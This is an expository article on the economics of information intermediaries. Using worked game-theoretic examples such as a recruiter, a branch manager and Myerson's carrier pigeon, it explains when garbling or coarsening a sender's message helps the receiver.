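# Intermediaries that coarsen information: when less disclosure helps the receiver

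## Why might a receiver want to know less?

An information intermediary is a third party that passes information from someone who has it to someone who must act on it. Rating agencies, certifiers, credit scorers, mediators and recommender systems are all intermediaries, and they rarely pass on everything they see. A rating agency, for example, reads a company's accounts and publishes a few letters. One reason is that short summaries are easier to use, but game theorists have found a less obvious one. When the informed party and the decision-maker want different things, a coarser summary can leave the decision-maker better informed in the end, because it changes what the informed party is willing to reveal.

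Suppose an employer (the receiver) is deciding whether to hire an applicant (the sender). The applicant knows whether she suits the job, but the employer does not. Her suitability is called the state, or her type. A recruiter (the intermediary) interviews her and tells the employer only "recommended" or "not recommended". Under full disclosure, the employer would see everything the recruiter sees. The difficulty arises because the applicant wants the job whether or not she suits it. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies how a receiver should limit her own view of a sender's message, and lists headhunters and staffing agencies among the intermediaries who may help her do so.

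### Deciding alone

Suppose the information comes from a test, with no applicant involved. There are two equally likely states, and the decision-maker earns 1 for an action that matches the state and 0 otherwise. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, computes the value of a signal in this setting. With no information, the best expected payoff is 1/2. With a signal that identifies the true state with probability q > 1/2, the best policy is to follow it, which gives an expected payoff of q. A test that is right 80% of the time therefore yields 0.8. If a careless clerk flips one result in four before passing it on, the accuracy and the expected payoff both fall to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

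The clerk's version is a garbling of the test. In general a signal is a table of probabilities σ(s | θ), the chance of each reading s in each state θ. A signal σ′ is a garbling of σ if someone could produce it from σ without knowing the state, by a rule γ(s′ | s) that turns each reading into a new one, perhaps at random:

σ′(s′ | θ) = Σₛ γ(s′ | s) σ(s | θ)

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that σ is at least as good as σ′ for every decision problem and every prior belief exactly when σ′ is a garbling of σ. If σ′ is a garbling, a receiver who holds σ can apply γ herself, flipping results as the clerk did, and then act as she would have acted on σ′, so she can do at least as well with σ. Conversely, if σ′ is not a garbling of σ, a receiver does better with σ′ in some decision problem. Many pairs of signals therefore can't be ranked, because neither is a garbling of the other.

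"At least as good" allows for ties. Liang compares one signal of accuracy 3/4 with two independent draws of it, like one reference for an applicant against two. Two references that agree give a belief of 9/10 in the state they indicate, and two that conflict leave the belief at 1/2. They agree 5/8 of the time, so an employer who only wants to match the state earns 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as with one reference. Suppose instead that a suitable hire earns 1, an unsuitable one loses 4 and turning the applicant away earns 0. Hiring after one good reference has an expected value of 3/4 − 1 = −0.25, so an employer with only one reference never hires. Hiring after two good references, which he gets 5/16 of the time, has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The second reference helps only in this second problem, but it can't hurt in any problem because the employer could always ignore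 it.

All of this holds the table σ fixed, so the chance of each test result in each state is the same whether or not the clerk tampers with the result afterwards. That is a fair assumption about a laboratory test, whose results don't depend on how they will be used. Whitmeyer observes that if the message came from nature, the receiver would always weakly prefer the message itself to a noisy version of it. But an applicant chooses her words knowing who will read them, so σ may change when the clerk tampers with her message.

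### When the sender has a stake

A sender's strategy is a plan for which message to send in each state. The parties are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own strategy and the receiver draws correct inferences from the sender's strategy. In a pooling equilibrium, all types of sender send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so whoever sees the message knows the type.

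Cheap talk costs the sender nothing, binds nobody and cannot be checked. In costly signalling, the cost of a message or action depends on the sender's type. In Michael Spence's model of education, for example, an able student can earn a degree at a lower cost than a weak one.

Suppose the applicant is equally likely to be suited or unsuited, and the employer again earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The job is worth 1 to the applicant. She can describe herself either way, but giving a false account lowers her payoff by 1/2 through preparation and worry. If the employer reads her account directly, there is no equilibrium in which every applicant is honest, because he would hire everyone who claimed to be suited, and an unsuited applicant would gain 1 by lying and lose only 1/2. There is also no equilibrium in which only some unsuited applicants are honest. Applicants who claimed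 to be suited would then be more likely suited than not, so the employer would hire them all, and every unsuited applicant would do better by lying. Every equilibrium is therefore a pooling one, and the employer is right half the time.

Now suppose a recruiter passes the applicant's account on to the employer, and everyone knows that she gets it backwards one time in four. An unsuited applicant who tells the truth still has a 1/4 chance of a recommendation. Lying raises the chance to 3/4, but subtracting the cost of 1/2 leaves the same 1/4, so the applicant gains nothing by lying. A suited applicant never had a reason to lie. Applicants therefore tell the truth, the employer follows the recommendation, and he is right 3/4 of the time.

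This does not contradict Blackwell's theorem. If the applicants were honest, the employer would do better with their raw accounts, which would always lead him to the right decision, than with the recruiter's muddled ones. But the applicants would not be honest if he read the raw accounts. As Whitmeyer explains, a more informative signal benefits the receiver for any fixed strategy of the sender, but less transparency may lead the sender to choose a more informative strategy. In his leading example, a senior manager must decide whether to close a branch, and the right garbling raises her payoff from 2/3 to 5/6.

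The size of the gain depends on how far the applicant's interests diverge from the employer's, which is captured here by c, the payoff she loses by lying. She stays honest as long as a lie raises her chance of the job by no more than c. When c is between 0 and 1, a recruiter who garbles her report can therefore help the employer, who is then right with probability at most 1/2 + c/2. When c = 0, the case known as cheap talk, she is honest only if both accounts give her the same chance of the job, so a recruiter is no use. When c is 1 or more, she would be honest with the employer directly, and a noisy recruiter only makes the information worse.

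Knowing less helps the employer only if he keeps to the arrangement. Once the recruiter has honest accounts on file, the employer would want to see the originals, and if applicants expected him to get them, they would go back to lying. He needs commitment, the power to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when breaking it would benefit him. An intermediary who really does withhold the originals supplies some of that power, since the employer cannot exploit what he has never seen.

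### The revelation principle

A recruiter could flip answers, grade on a ten-point scale, hold three rounds of interviews or do something nobody has thought of yet. To find out what the best intermediary can achieve, we need a way to search through all of these possibilities, and the revelation principle provides one. Several economists independently found versions of it in the 1970s, and Roger Myerson (1982) and Françoise Forges (1986) worked out the form that applies to communication through a mediator.

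In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes a trustworthy mediator who hears everyone's private information in confidence and then recommends an action to each person. He explains that any equilibrium of any institution is equivalent to a mediation plan in which honesty and obedience are themselves an equilibrium. In the proof, the mediator simulates the original arrangement. For example, applicants might exaggerate, a recruiter might grade them out of ten, and the employer might discount the grade. A mediator who asks for the truth can work out how an applicant would have exaggerated, what grade she would have got and how the employer would have acted, and then recommend that action. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator or disobeying her, they could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original arrangement,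 so that arrangement would not have been an equilibrium.

For one sender and one receiver, a mediator is therefore just a table π(a | θ), the probability of recommending action a after the report θ. Write μ(θ) for the prior probability of each state and u_S and u_R for the payoffs of sender and receiver. The table has to pass two tests. The truthfulness constraint requires that no type gains by imitating another:

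Σₐ π(a | θ) u_S(a, θ) ≥ Σₐ π(a | θ′) u_S(a, θ), for every true θ and every false report θ′

The obedience constraint requires that the receiver, given what a recommendation reveals, wants to follow it:

Σ_θ μ(θ) π(a | θ) u_R(a, θ) ≥ Σ_θ μ(θ) π(a | θ) u_R(a′, θ), for every recommended a and every alternative a′

Both are linear in π, and so is the receiver's expected payoff, so in cheap-talk games with finitely many states and actions, the best mediator can be found by linear programming. Costly messages complicate this because replacing a degree with a free statement of ability changes the sender's incentives. Whitmeyer shows that the mediator can still report just a recommended action, but the sender still chooses among the original messages at their original cost.

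Myerson's lecture gives an example in which a mediator must give up some beneficial trades to get truthful reports. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, all equally likely, and each knows only their own value. If the mediator splits the difference between the reported values, a seller with value $0 expects $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Myerson changes the plan so that when either the seller reports $80 or the buyer reports $20, but not both, the trade goes ahead with probability 5/6, at the value that trader reported. The seller with value $0 now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, but one time in twelve the mediator turns down a trade that would have benefited both sides. The plan also requires the mediator to keep the buyer's report secret from the seller. If a seller with value $0 learned before reporting that the buyer had reported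 $100, he would expect about $67 from lying and $50 from telling the truth.

The same loss also occurs outside haggling. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study games such as price competition between firms, where every player has private information and acts. Whenever sharing information could raise the players' total payoff, a mediator who has to elicit it achieves strictly less than one free of the truth-telling constraints. Players in these games can also lie to the mediator and then disobey it, which makes the constraints harder to write down. In the plain sender–receiver case, the sender only talks and the receiver only acts, so the two constraints can be written separately, as they are above.

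The revelation principle does not guarantee that people will play the honest equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design identifies this as a problem the principle left open, since one mechanism may have several equilibria, some of them bad. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that a designer can safely restrict attention to truthful mechanisms in every environment only if she assumes that people play her favourite equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, reaches the same conclusion for recommendations in games of incomplete information. Reducing a signal to bare instructions can remove details that had kept several receivers from coordinating on a worse outcome.

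In the recruiter example, an error rate of exactly 25% leaves an unsuited applicant indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so there is an equilibrium in which she lies as well as an honest one. If the error rate rises to 30%, a lie can change her chance of getting the job by at most 40 percentage points, whatever the employer does. That is too little to make lying worthwhile, so honesty is the only equilibrium. The employer is then right 70% of the time rather than 75%, which seems a reasonable loss of accuracy in exchange for guaranteed honesty.

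### Four things "less disclosure" can mean

People who argue about transparency often have different changes in mind, and these do not have the same effects.

An intermediary can coarsen information by merging several messages into one without randomness, as when a score of 0 to 100 becomes a grade of A to E. Coarsening is always a garbling. The hiring example has only two possible messages, so merging them removes all the information and returns the employer to 1/2. When there are many messages, the intermediary can merge some of them and still convey information.

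Adding noise, as the muddled recruiter does, is also a garbling. It can adjust a sender's incentives more finely than merging can. Making a noisy test more precise can backfire for the same reason that noise can help. In the model of *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), moderately bad types respond to a more precise test by putting in more effort. Above a certain level of precision, this makes a more precise test worse at telling them from good types, even though it gets better at telling clearly bad types from good ones.

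The recruiter's garbling helps the employer only if applicants know about it. If the recruiter garbles in secret and applicants believe their accounts go through untouched, the unsuited ones lie just as before, and the employer gains nothing. Secrecy about rules can still help a designer in other settings. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) find that when several principals compete, one of them can secure a higher guaranteed payoff against her rivals' threats by telling agents different things about how her mechanism works. Her gain comes from the agents' unequal knowledge, not from a coarser report reaching a receiver.

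Finally, one can give the sender less information to begin with. This limits what the receiver can learn, but it also loosens the truthfulness constraint. A sender who can tell two states apart must be willing to report honestly in each. If she can't tell them apart, honesty only has to be in her interest on average over the two, so a gain from lying in one state can be offset by a loss from lying in the other.

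### The contrast with Bayesian persuasion

In the better-known literature on Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender designs the coarse signal and commits to it before anyone knows the state. Suppose a new drug is good with probability 1/3 and a regulator wants to approve only good drugs. The company designs a trial that every good drug passes and half of the bad ones pass too. A drug that passes is equally likely to be good or bad, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it. The company therefore wins approval 2/3 of the time, compared with 1/3 under a fully accurate trial. The regulator makes the right decision 2/3 of the time, no better than if she had rejected every drug without looking at the trial.

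There, the coarseness serves the sender, and the receiver would gain from full disclosure. How much the sender hides depends on how the receiver responds. In *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026), a sender pools fewer states and reveals more when the receiver is less rational, meaning that her choices react less sharply to what she learns. Whitmeyer calls his own problem the inverse of persuasion. In it, the receiver picks the signal, and the facts that feed it pass through a sender who will change his message when the signal changes, whereas the drug's quality is fixed in advance.

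## How can hiding part of a message help the person who receives it?

The recruiter's applicants sent their messages in words, but an action can carry information too. In the leading example of *Bayesian Elicitation*, a firm's chief operations officer (the COO, who is the receiver) must decide whether to close a local branch. The branch manager (the sender) knows whether the branch is viable. The COO knows only that it is viable with probability 2/3. She earns 1 for keeping a viable branch open or closing a non-viable one, and 0 for a mistake. The manager's message is his decision on whether to invest in new equipment. Whitmeyer gives him these payoffs:

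| State of the branch | Invests, stays open | Invests, closes | Does not invest, stays open | Does not invest, closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Not viable | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In both rows, keeping the branch open is worth 2 to the manager. Making the right investment decision, which means investing only if the branch is viable, is worth 1. He would therefore rather make the wrong decision and keep his branch than make the right one and lose it.

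### From full disclosure to silence

Suppose the COO sees whether each manager invested, and keeps his branch open after one decision but closes it after the other. Every manager would then make the decision that keeps his branch open, since that gains him 2 and costs him at most 1. If she kept the branch open whatever he did, each manager would make the right investment decision. But his decision would then reveal the state, and she would want to close every branch that had not invested. Letting her randomise doesn't help. Only pooling equilibria remain, such as the one in which every manager invests. There, the COO learns nothing, keeps every branch open and is right 2/3 of the time.

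Suppose an intermediary, a middle manager, sees the investment decision and the COO sees only his report. If he always reports that everything is fine, the branch manager has no reason to distort the decision and invests exactly when the branch is viable. The middle manager can then tell from the decision whether the branch is viable, but the COO hears the same report either way, so she is again right 2/3 of the time.

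The COO does better with a report between these extremes. The middle manager says "fine" whenever the branch manager invests. When the branch manager does not invest, the middle manager says "fine" or "bad" with equal probability. The branch manager still makes the right investment, as shown below. After "bad", the COO knows that the branch is not viable and closes it. After "fine", the probability that it is viable is (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 4/5, so she keeps it open. She is right about every viable branch and half of the others, so her probability of making the correct decision is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

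The figure of one half comes from the truthfulness constraint of the manager whose branch is not viable. Let p be the probability that the branch closes after he invests and q the probability that it closes after he doesn't. Investing gives him 2 − 2p and not investing gives him 3 − 2q, so he is willing to refrain from investing if

3 − 2q ≥ 2 − 2p, which means q ≤ p + 1/2.

The manager of a viable branch has the opposite investment preference, and his constraint is slack. The COO is right with probability (2/3)(1 − p) + (1/3)q. Raising p slightly would let her raise q by the same amount, but viable branches are twice as common as non-viable ones, so the loss in accuracy would be twice the gain. The best choice is therefore p = 0 and q = 1/2.

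If fewer than half of branches were viable, the best rule would be the reverse, with the middle manager saying "bad" after every failure to invest and after half of the investments. The COO gains most when the two states are equally likely, in which case the garbling raises her payoff from 1/2 to 3/4.

How the managers fare depends on what would have happened without the middle manager. Suppose it would have been the pooling equilibrium, where everyone invests. The manager of a viable branch gets 3 either way. The manager of a non-viable branch gets 2 in the pooling equilibrium, from a wasted investment and an open branch. With the garbled report he gets 3 half the time and 1 half the time, which also averages 2. Nobody loses on average, and the COO gets the whole gain. Compared with total silence, under which he gets 3 for certain, the manager of a non-viable branch loses 1 on average.

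There is also a pooling equilibrium in which nobody invests, because the COO would take an investment as a bad sign. Compared with this equilibrium, the garbling lowers the payoff of managers of non-viable branches by 1 and raises the payoff of managers of viable ones by 1. But the COO's belief is hard to defend. In the pooling equilibrium, the manager of a non-viable branch already gets 3, the most he can get, so only the manager of a viable branch could gain by investing.

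### Where the gain comes from

In his 2013 working paper *The Benefits of Miscommunication*, Armin Rick studies what noise can add in general. He counts the welfare of every type of sender as well as the receiver's, and assumes that the receiver cares about messages only for the information in them. As Whitmeyer reports, Rick shows that any benefit must come from at least one of two sources. Noise can remove a sender's gain from switching to a message that nobody uses in equilibrium. It can also widen the set of sender strategies that lead the receiver to a given distribution of beliefs.

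The branch example uses the wider set of strategies. The COO ends up believing that the branch is viable with probability 4/5 or with probability 0. With full disclosure, she would hold the same beliefs if half of the managers with non-viable branches invested and half did not. That can't be an equilibrium, because those who didn't invest would lose their branches for certain and would rather copy the others. When the middle manager does the randomising, each of these managers faces the same even chance and none has to waste money on equipment. The COO still learns as much as she would have if half of them had invested under full disclosure.

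Hiding part of a message can also help the receiver by giving the sender less reason to send it. The American Economic Association lets each candidate on the academic job market send a signal of interest to two employers, and Whitmeyer studies a simplified version with one school and one signal. The candidate's quality θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The school's payoff is θ if it interviews the candidate and 2/3 if it doesn't. An interview is also worth θ to the candidate, and sending the signal lowers the candidate's payoff by 1/3 because the candidate could have used it elsewhere.

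If the school sees every signal and interviews everyone who sends one, all candidates above 1/3 send it. Their average quality is 2/3, the same as what the school earns without them, so the signal is worthless to it. Suppose instead that an email filter lets through only 1/√3, or about 58%, of signals, chosen at random. A candidate of quality θ now sends one only if 0.58 × θ is at least 1/3, so θ must be at least about 0.58. The average quality of those who signal rises to 0.79, and the school's expected payoff rises from 0.667 to 0.696, even though the filter blocks signals from 42% of the candidates the school would like to interview.

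Like the recruiter, the filter replaces a commitment by the school to ignore some signals. A school that saw every signal would have no reason to ignore 42% of them, since each would come from a candidate worth interviewing.

### Choosing what to see and committing to what to do

Whitmeyer's main theorem makes that substitution precise. In his model, a sender who knows the state θ chooses a message m, and the receiver then takes an action a. The sender's payoff u_S(m, a, θ) may depend on all three, so the model covers both cheap talk and costly signalling. The receiver's payoff u_R(a, θ) does not depend on m, so she cares about the message only as information about the state. Whitmeyer calls such games simple.

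Before the game, the receiver publicly chooses a garbling π(x | m), the probability of seeing report x after message m. As with the mediators in the last section, the reports can just be recommended actions, subject to truthfulness and obedience constraints. The sender may have to randomise between messages in the best design, unlike someone reporting to a mediator in a cheap-talk game.

Suppose a second receiver sees every message and can commit to a decision rule π(a | m), the probability of taking action a after message m. Her rule must satisfy the same truthfulness constraint, but there is no obedience constraint because she has committed to following the rule. She can use a decision rule to copy anything the first receiver can achieve with a garbling, so commitment to decisions is always at least as good.

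Whitmeyer proves that in a simple game with two actions, the two are equally good. The proof begins by showing that under the best decision rule, each type of sender can send a single message. A type that randomises must be indifferent between the messages it uses, so it is willing to send only the one the receiver likes best. Because the rule is fixed in advance, this switch doesn't change any other type's incentives.

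Call the two actions a₁ and a₂, and write v_θ and w_θ for the receiver's payoffs from them in state θ. Let π_θ be the probability that the best rule leads to a₁ in state θ, and let μ(θ) be the prior. Her payoff is

V = Σ_θ μ(θ) [π_θ v_θ + (1 − π_θ) w_θ]

She could have committed to take a₁ whatever the message, so V is at least Σ_θ μ(θ) v_θ. Subtracting Σ_θ μ(θ) π_θ v_θ from both sides leaves

Σ_θ μ(θ) (1 − π_θ) w_θ ≥ Σ_θ μ(θ) (1 − π_θ) v_θ

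This is the obedience constraint for a₂, so the receiver is willing to take a₂ when the rule calls for it, even if she isn't bound by the rule. She could also have committed to always take a₂, and the same subtraction gives the constraint for a₁. The best decision rule therefore works just as well when it is given to her as recommendations.

The argument works only if there is just one way to disobey each recommendation. A COO who kept the branch open after "bad" would be keeping every branch open, which she could have done without any report. So if the rule was worth adopting, she can't gain by disobeying it.

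The theorem makes the design problem easier. For each assignment of messages to types, the designer can find the best decision rule by solving a linear program, and then pick the best of these solutions. Whitmeyer's 2024 revision extends the result to any number of senders, which matters for committees and courts. Economists who study a principal's decision to approve a policy or convict a defendant often assume that she can commit to the decision itself. By this result, it is enough that she can commit to what she will see.

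In one application, an investor can buy a firm for 7. The firm is worth 10γ to her, where γ is its chance of success and is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. She would lose 4 on the weakest firm, lose 1 on the middle one and gain 2 on the strongest. Her average loss would be 1, so she doesn't buy without more information. The firm's chief executive knows γ and wants to sell. Before the sale, he divides a budget between a safe venture and a risky one that succeeds with probability γ, so his choice could reveal what he knows. If the investor sees that choice, chief executives of weaker firms imitate the strongest firm's, and she never buys at a profit.

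Whitmeyer finds that under the best garbling, the weakest firm puts nothing into the risky venture and never sells. The middle firm puts in 40/41 of the budget and sells 78% of the time, and the strongest puts in everything and sells 88% of the time. The investor's expected profit is about 0.3. The two stronger firms would put in less if they were investing only for themselves (5/13 and 40/41, respectively), but the extra risk keeps the weakest firm from imitating them. Whitmeyer suggests that an online form could do the garbling. It would fail any firm that had not made one of the two large investments. One time in ten, it would ask the remaining firms which of the two they had made, and otherwise it would grade them partly at random.

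### When a summary falls short of a promise

The equivalence can fail when there are three actions. The 2024 revision of the paper recasts the branch story as the Beer–Quiche game, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987. The sender, who is either strong or a wimp, orders beer or quiche. The receiver wants to fight him only if he is a wimp. A strong sender prefers beer and a wimp prefers quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. The middle manager becomes a waiter who garbles the order, and the receiver's payoffs are still 2/3 and 5/6.

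The 2020 version of the paper also has a variant with a third action, h, which gives the receiver a payoff of 1/2 whoever the sender is. A wimp likes h as much as being left alone, while a strong man dislikes it as much as a fight. A wimp will order quiche as long as the receiver fights him no more than 2/5 of the time. The best decision rule is to leave beer drinkers alone, fight 2/5 of quiche eaters, and choose h for the rest. If 2/3 of senders are strong, the receiver's expected payoff is 2/3 + 1/3 × (2/5 + 3/5 × 1/2) = 0.9.

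No waiter can reproduce that rule, because the receiver would infer from a recommendation of h that the man had ordered quiche and must be a wimp. She would then fight him for a payoff of 1 rather than choose h for 1/2. She is willing to choose h only when she thinks the two types are equally likely, and then it gives her no more than either of the other actions. The best garbling therefore does not use h. It reports 3/5 of wimps as if they had ordered beer, so she leaves them alone, and her payoff is 0.8.

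The gap can be wider when the receiver has many actions. Whitmeyer also studies a receiver who picks a number between 0 and 1 to match a state that is either 0 or 1. Her loss is the expected squared error. The sender's ideal number is higher than hers by a bias b, and misreporting the state lowers his payoff by c. Suppose the states are equally likely, with b = 0.75 and c = 0.25. If the receiver reads the reports herself, the sender always reports that the state is 1, so she chooses 1/2 and her loss is 0.25.

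By Whitmeyer's formulas, the best garbling for these numbers passes on 83% of reports of 1 unchanged and merges the rest with the reports of 0. After a merged report, the receiver thinks that the state is 1 with probability 0.15, so she chooses 0.15. Her loss falls to 0.07. If she could commit to a decision rule, she would choose 1 after a report of 1 and 0.19 after a report of 0, and her loss would be 0.02. Choosing 0.19 rewards the sender for honesty when the state is 0, but she would know the state from his report, so without a binding promise she would choose 0. A garbling can reward the honest low sender only by leaving her unsure whether the state is 0, which makes her choices less accurate. The best garbling becomes more informative as the bias shrinks or the cost of misreporting grows.

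Even with two actions, the equivalence can fail if the receiver cares about the message itself. Suppose that education makes workers more productive, and that a firm would profit from hiring any applicant, educated or not. The firm would like to announce that it hires only graduates, so that applicants study. But once someone arrives without a degree, hiring them is still profitable. Whitmeyer points out that no report could persuade the firm to carry out its threat, because nothing the firm could learn would make rejection worthwhile. The earlier proof fails here because disobedience now yields something the firm could not have had from the start. If it had promised to hire everyone, nobody would have studied, but by breaking its threat after applicants have studied, it would hire everyone and still benefit from their education.

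Whitmeyer also shows that the theorem can still hold when the receiver cares about the message itself. If a garbling already makes the receiver strictly better off than ignorance would, the theorem holds as long as the receiver's preference over messages is small enough. It also holds for larger preferences when the receiver likes the same message best in every state and every sender would choose that message if nobody were watching. His example is an incumbent politician who can raise barriers to his own removal, which somewhat harms both him and voters. Both would prefer the lowest possible barriers, and when voters see everything, good and bad incumbents alike set them that low. Under the best garbling, good incumbents raise the barriers and bad ones don't, and the press sometimes declines to report the low barriers that would reveal a bad incumbent.

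### Free information before the game

A receiver might also learn something in public before the sender chooses his message. The COO could commission an independent study of the branch and share it with the manager. Free information never hurts someone deciding alone, but in a game it also changes what the sender will reveal, which can leave the receiver worse off on average. Whitmeyer (2020) works out when this can happen in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*

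Under full disclosure, free news never hurts the receiver in a simple game if there are only two states, because news can then only move her belief up or down. A small movement leaves the old equilibrium available. A movement large enough to destroy that equilibrium takes her belief further than the sender's messages would have, so she learns more from the news than she loses from the sender's silence. With two actions, news is also harmless if there are at most three states, if the sender has at most two messages, or if the game is one of cheap talk.

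Outside these conditions, more information can hurt the receiver. Whitmeyer constructs a costly-signalling game with four states, three messages and two actions. The receiver should take action a₂ in states 1 and 2, for a payoff of 1. In states 3 and 4 she should take a₁, for a payoff of 1 in state 3 and 2 in state 4. States 1 to 4 have probabilities 1/3, μ, 1/8 and 13/24 − μ.

In the best equilibrium, the sender uses the same message in states 2 and 4, and the receiver responds to it with a₁. She is willing to do so only if 2(13/24 − μ) ≥ μ, or equivalently μ ≤ 13/36. If μ is higher, she would take a₂ instead, the sender would no longer have an incentive to follow this strategy, and the receiver would get no useful information.

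Suppose μ is 13/36, so her payoff is 0.819, and news then moves μ to 12/36 or 14/36 with equal probability. She expects 0.875 after favourable news and 0.722 after unfavourable news. The average is 0.799, so she would refuse to look at the news if she could. With the best garbling, she still gets 0.819 after unfavourable news, and the average rises to 0.847.

This protection holds generally in simple games with two actions. A receiver who can commit to a decision rule can keep the rule she would have used without the news. The sender responds to her rule, not her beliefs, so he behaves as before and her average payoff is unchanged. If the news makes another rule better, she can switch to it. With two actions, the best garbling does as well as the best rule, so free news can't hurt a receiver who relies on the best garbling either.

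With three actions, news can hurt even a receiver who chooses the best garbling. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the sender's type is low, medium or high and talk is cheap. Every type gets 1 if the receiver chooses l or s and 0 if she chooses x. Her own payoffs are:

| Action | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The low and medium types each have probability 1/4, and the high type has probability 1/2. If the receiver learns nothing, she chooses l and gets 5/4. She does a little better when the high type sends one message, the low type sends another and the medium type randomises between them. If she were sure that the type was low, she would choose x. She chooses s after the low type's message only because the medium type also sends it often enough to keep the probability of the low type at or below 13/24. This requires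 the medium type to send it with probability 11/13, and her payoff is then 67/52, or about 1.288.

Now suppose that public news changes the probability of the low type to either 1/12 or 5/12, with equal chances, and moves the high type's probability the other way. In the first case, the same kind of equilibrium still exists and gives the receiver 83/52. In the second, there are so many low types that the receiver would respond with x even if all the low and medium types sent the same message, so low types would send something else. The best remaining equilibrium separates the high type from the medium type, with the low type randomising, and gives her only 127/132. Her average payoff is 2195/1716, or about 1.279.

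The drop is less than 1%, but no garbling can undo it, because Whitmeyer shows that these payoffs are already the highest the receiver could get under any garbling. If she could bind herself, she would get 133/96, or about 1.385, with or without the news. She would promise to choose s when she knew that the type was low. Without a binding promise, she would choose x instead.

### When the receiver can look behind the summary

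In all of these examples, the receiver must be unable to go around the intermediary. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, argues similarly that an employer who can more easily learn how a manager has performed may find it harder to commit to threats, because better information undermines her promise not to renegotiate. The manager's incentives then weaken. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, shows that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows, which is closer to the COO's problem.

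The branch example shows how much information can leak before such an arrangement fails. Suppose that gossip reveals the manager's investment decision to the COO with probability λ. If she learns that he didn't invest, she closes the branch. His total risk of closure after not investing is λ + (1 − λ)q, where q is now the chance that the middle manager says "bad" when there is no gossip. The manager of a non-viable branch stays honest as long as this risk is at most 1/2.

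If λ is 0.2, the middle manager can compensate by lowering q to 0.375, and the COO still gets 5/6. If λ is above 1/2, no adjustment is enough, so all managers pool and she is back to 2/3. Even a small leak wipes out her whole gain if the middle manager doesn't expect it and keeps saying "bad" half the time.

The middle manager must also follow his instructions. Whitmeyer assumes the intermediary is neutral and suggests that reputation could keep one honest, since nobody would pay a biased intermediary.

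The results also compare the receiver's best equilibria under different arrangements. As in the recruiter example, the best garbling allows a pooling equilibrium as well as the honest one, and a little more noise eliminates the pooling equilibrium. If the middle manager says "bad" only 40% of the time, the COO is guaranteed 0.8, whereas the best garbling gives 5/6 only if the honest equilibrium is played.

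The finding that news can hurt the receiver depends just as much on which equilibrium is played. In the example with low, medium and high types, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender reveals nothing. A receiver who expected that equilibrium would in effect be deciding alone, so free information could never harm her. News can harm her only if it makes her lose a better equilibrium that she would otherwise have had.

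### Inattentive parents

Biologists have found similar effects in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith devised as a simple model of begging. As *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes it, a child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child can send a costly signal or stay silent, and the parent then decides whether to give it a resource. Either of them would benefit from the resource, but a needy child would benefit more than a healthy one. If the signal is costly enough, healthy children don't find it worth sending, so the parent can trust it.

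In 1998, Michael Lachmann and Carl Bergstrom gave an example in which the parent gains from some errors of perception. Whitmeyer reports more generally, from his own work on the game, that a parent never loses by being somewhat inattentive and often gains. Inattention works much like the email filter. If the parent notices only some of the signals, a healthy child has less to gain from a false one, so signals so easy to send that healthy children would fake them for an attentive parent can become honest. However, some needy children go without because the parent misses their signals. A parent with limited senses can also resist a second look more easily than the COO can.

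The game may describe fewer real cases of begging than its fame suggests. *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) notes that the original analysis overlooked an important outcome. For most possible parameter values, the evolutionarily stable result is that the child doesn't signal and the parent shares the resource anyway.

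## What does a neutral mediator add when talk costs nothing?

The muddled recruiter didn't help when applicants could lie without penalty, because they all wanted the same decision. When different types of sender want different decisions, a noisy channel can make honest communication possible even without a penalty for lying.

Myerson illustrated this in a 1991 textbook with a story about a carrier pigeon. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs. The state is A or B with equal probability, the sender knows which, and the receiver chooses X, Y or Z. In each cell, the sender's payoff comes first:

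| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

With no information, the receiver chooses Y and gets 2, since X and Z would each give him 1.5 on average. If he were sure of the state, he would choose X in state A and Z in state B. The sender wants him to know the state when it is A, but to stay unsure when it is B so that he chooses Y.

If messages always get through, the sender can't tell the receiver anything useful. In state A she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so she sends whichever message makes A look most likely. She would therefore send a message that led to a different action only in state B, and the receiver would respond to it with Z. But Z is her worst outcome in state B, so she would send the same message there as in state A.

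Now suppose the sender can communicate only by a pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases it in state A and keeps it in state B. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If no pigeon arrives, the probability of state A is (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3. Y and Z then both give him an expected payoff of 2, so he is willing to choose Y.

In state A, the sender gets 1 on average by releasing the pigeon and 0 by keeping it. In state B, she gets 2 by keeping it and 1.5 by releasing it. She therefore has no reason to deviate in either state. The receiver's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.25, and the sender's rises from 1 to 1.5.

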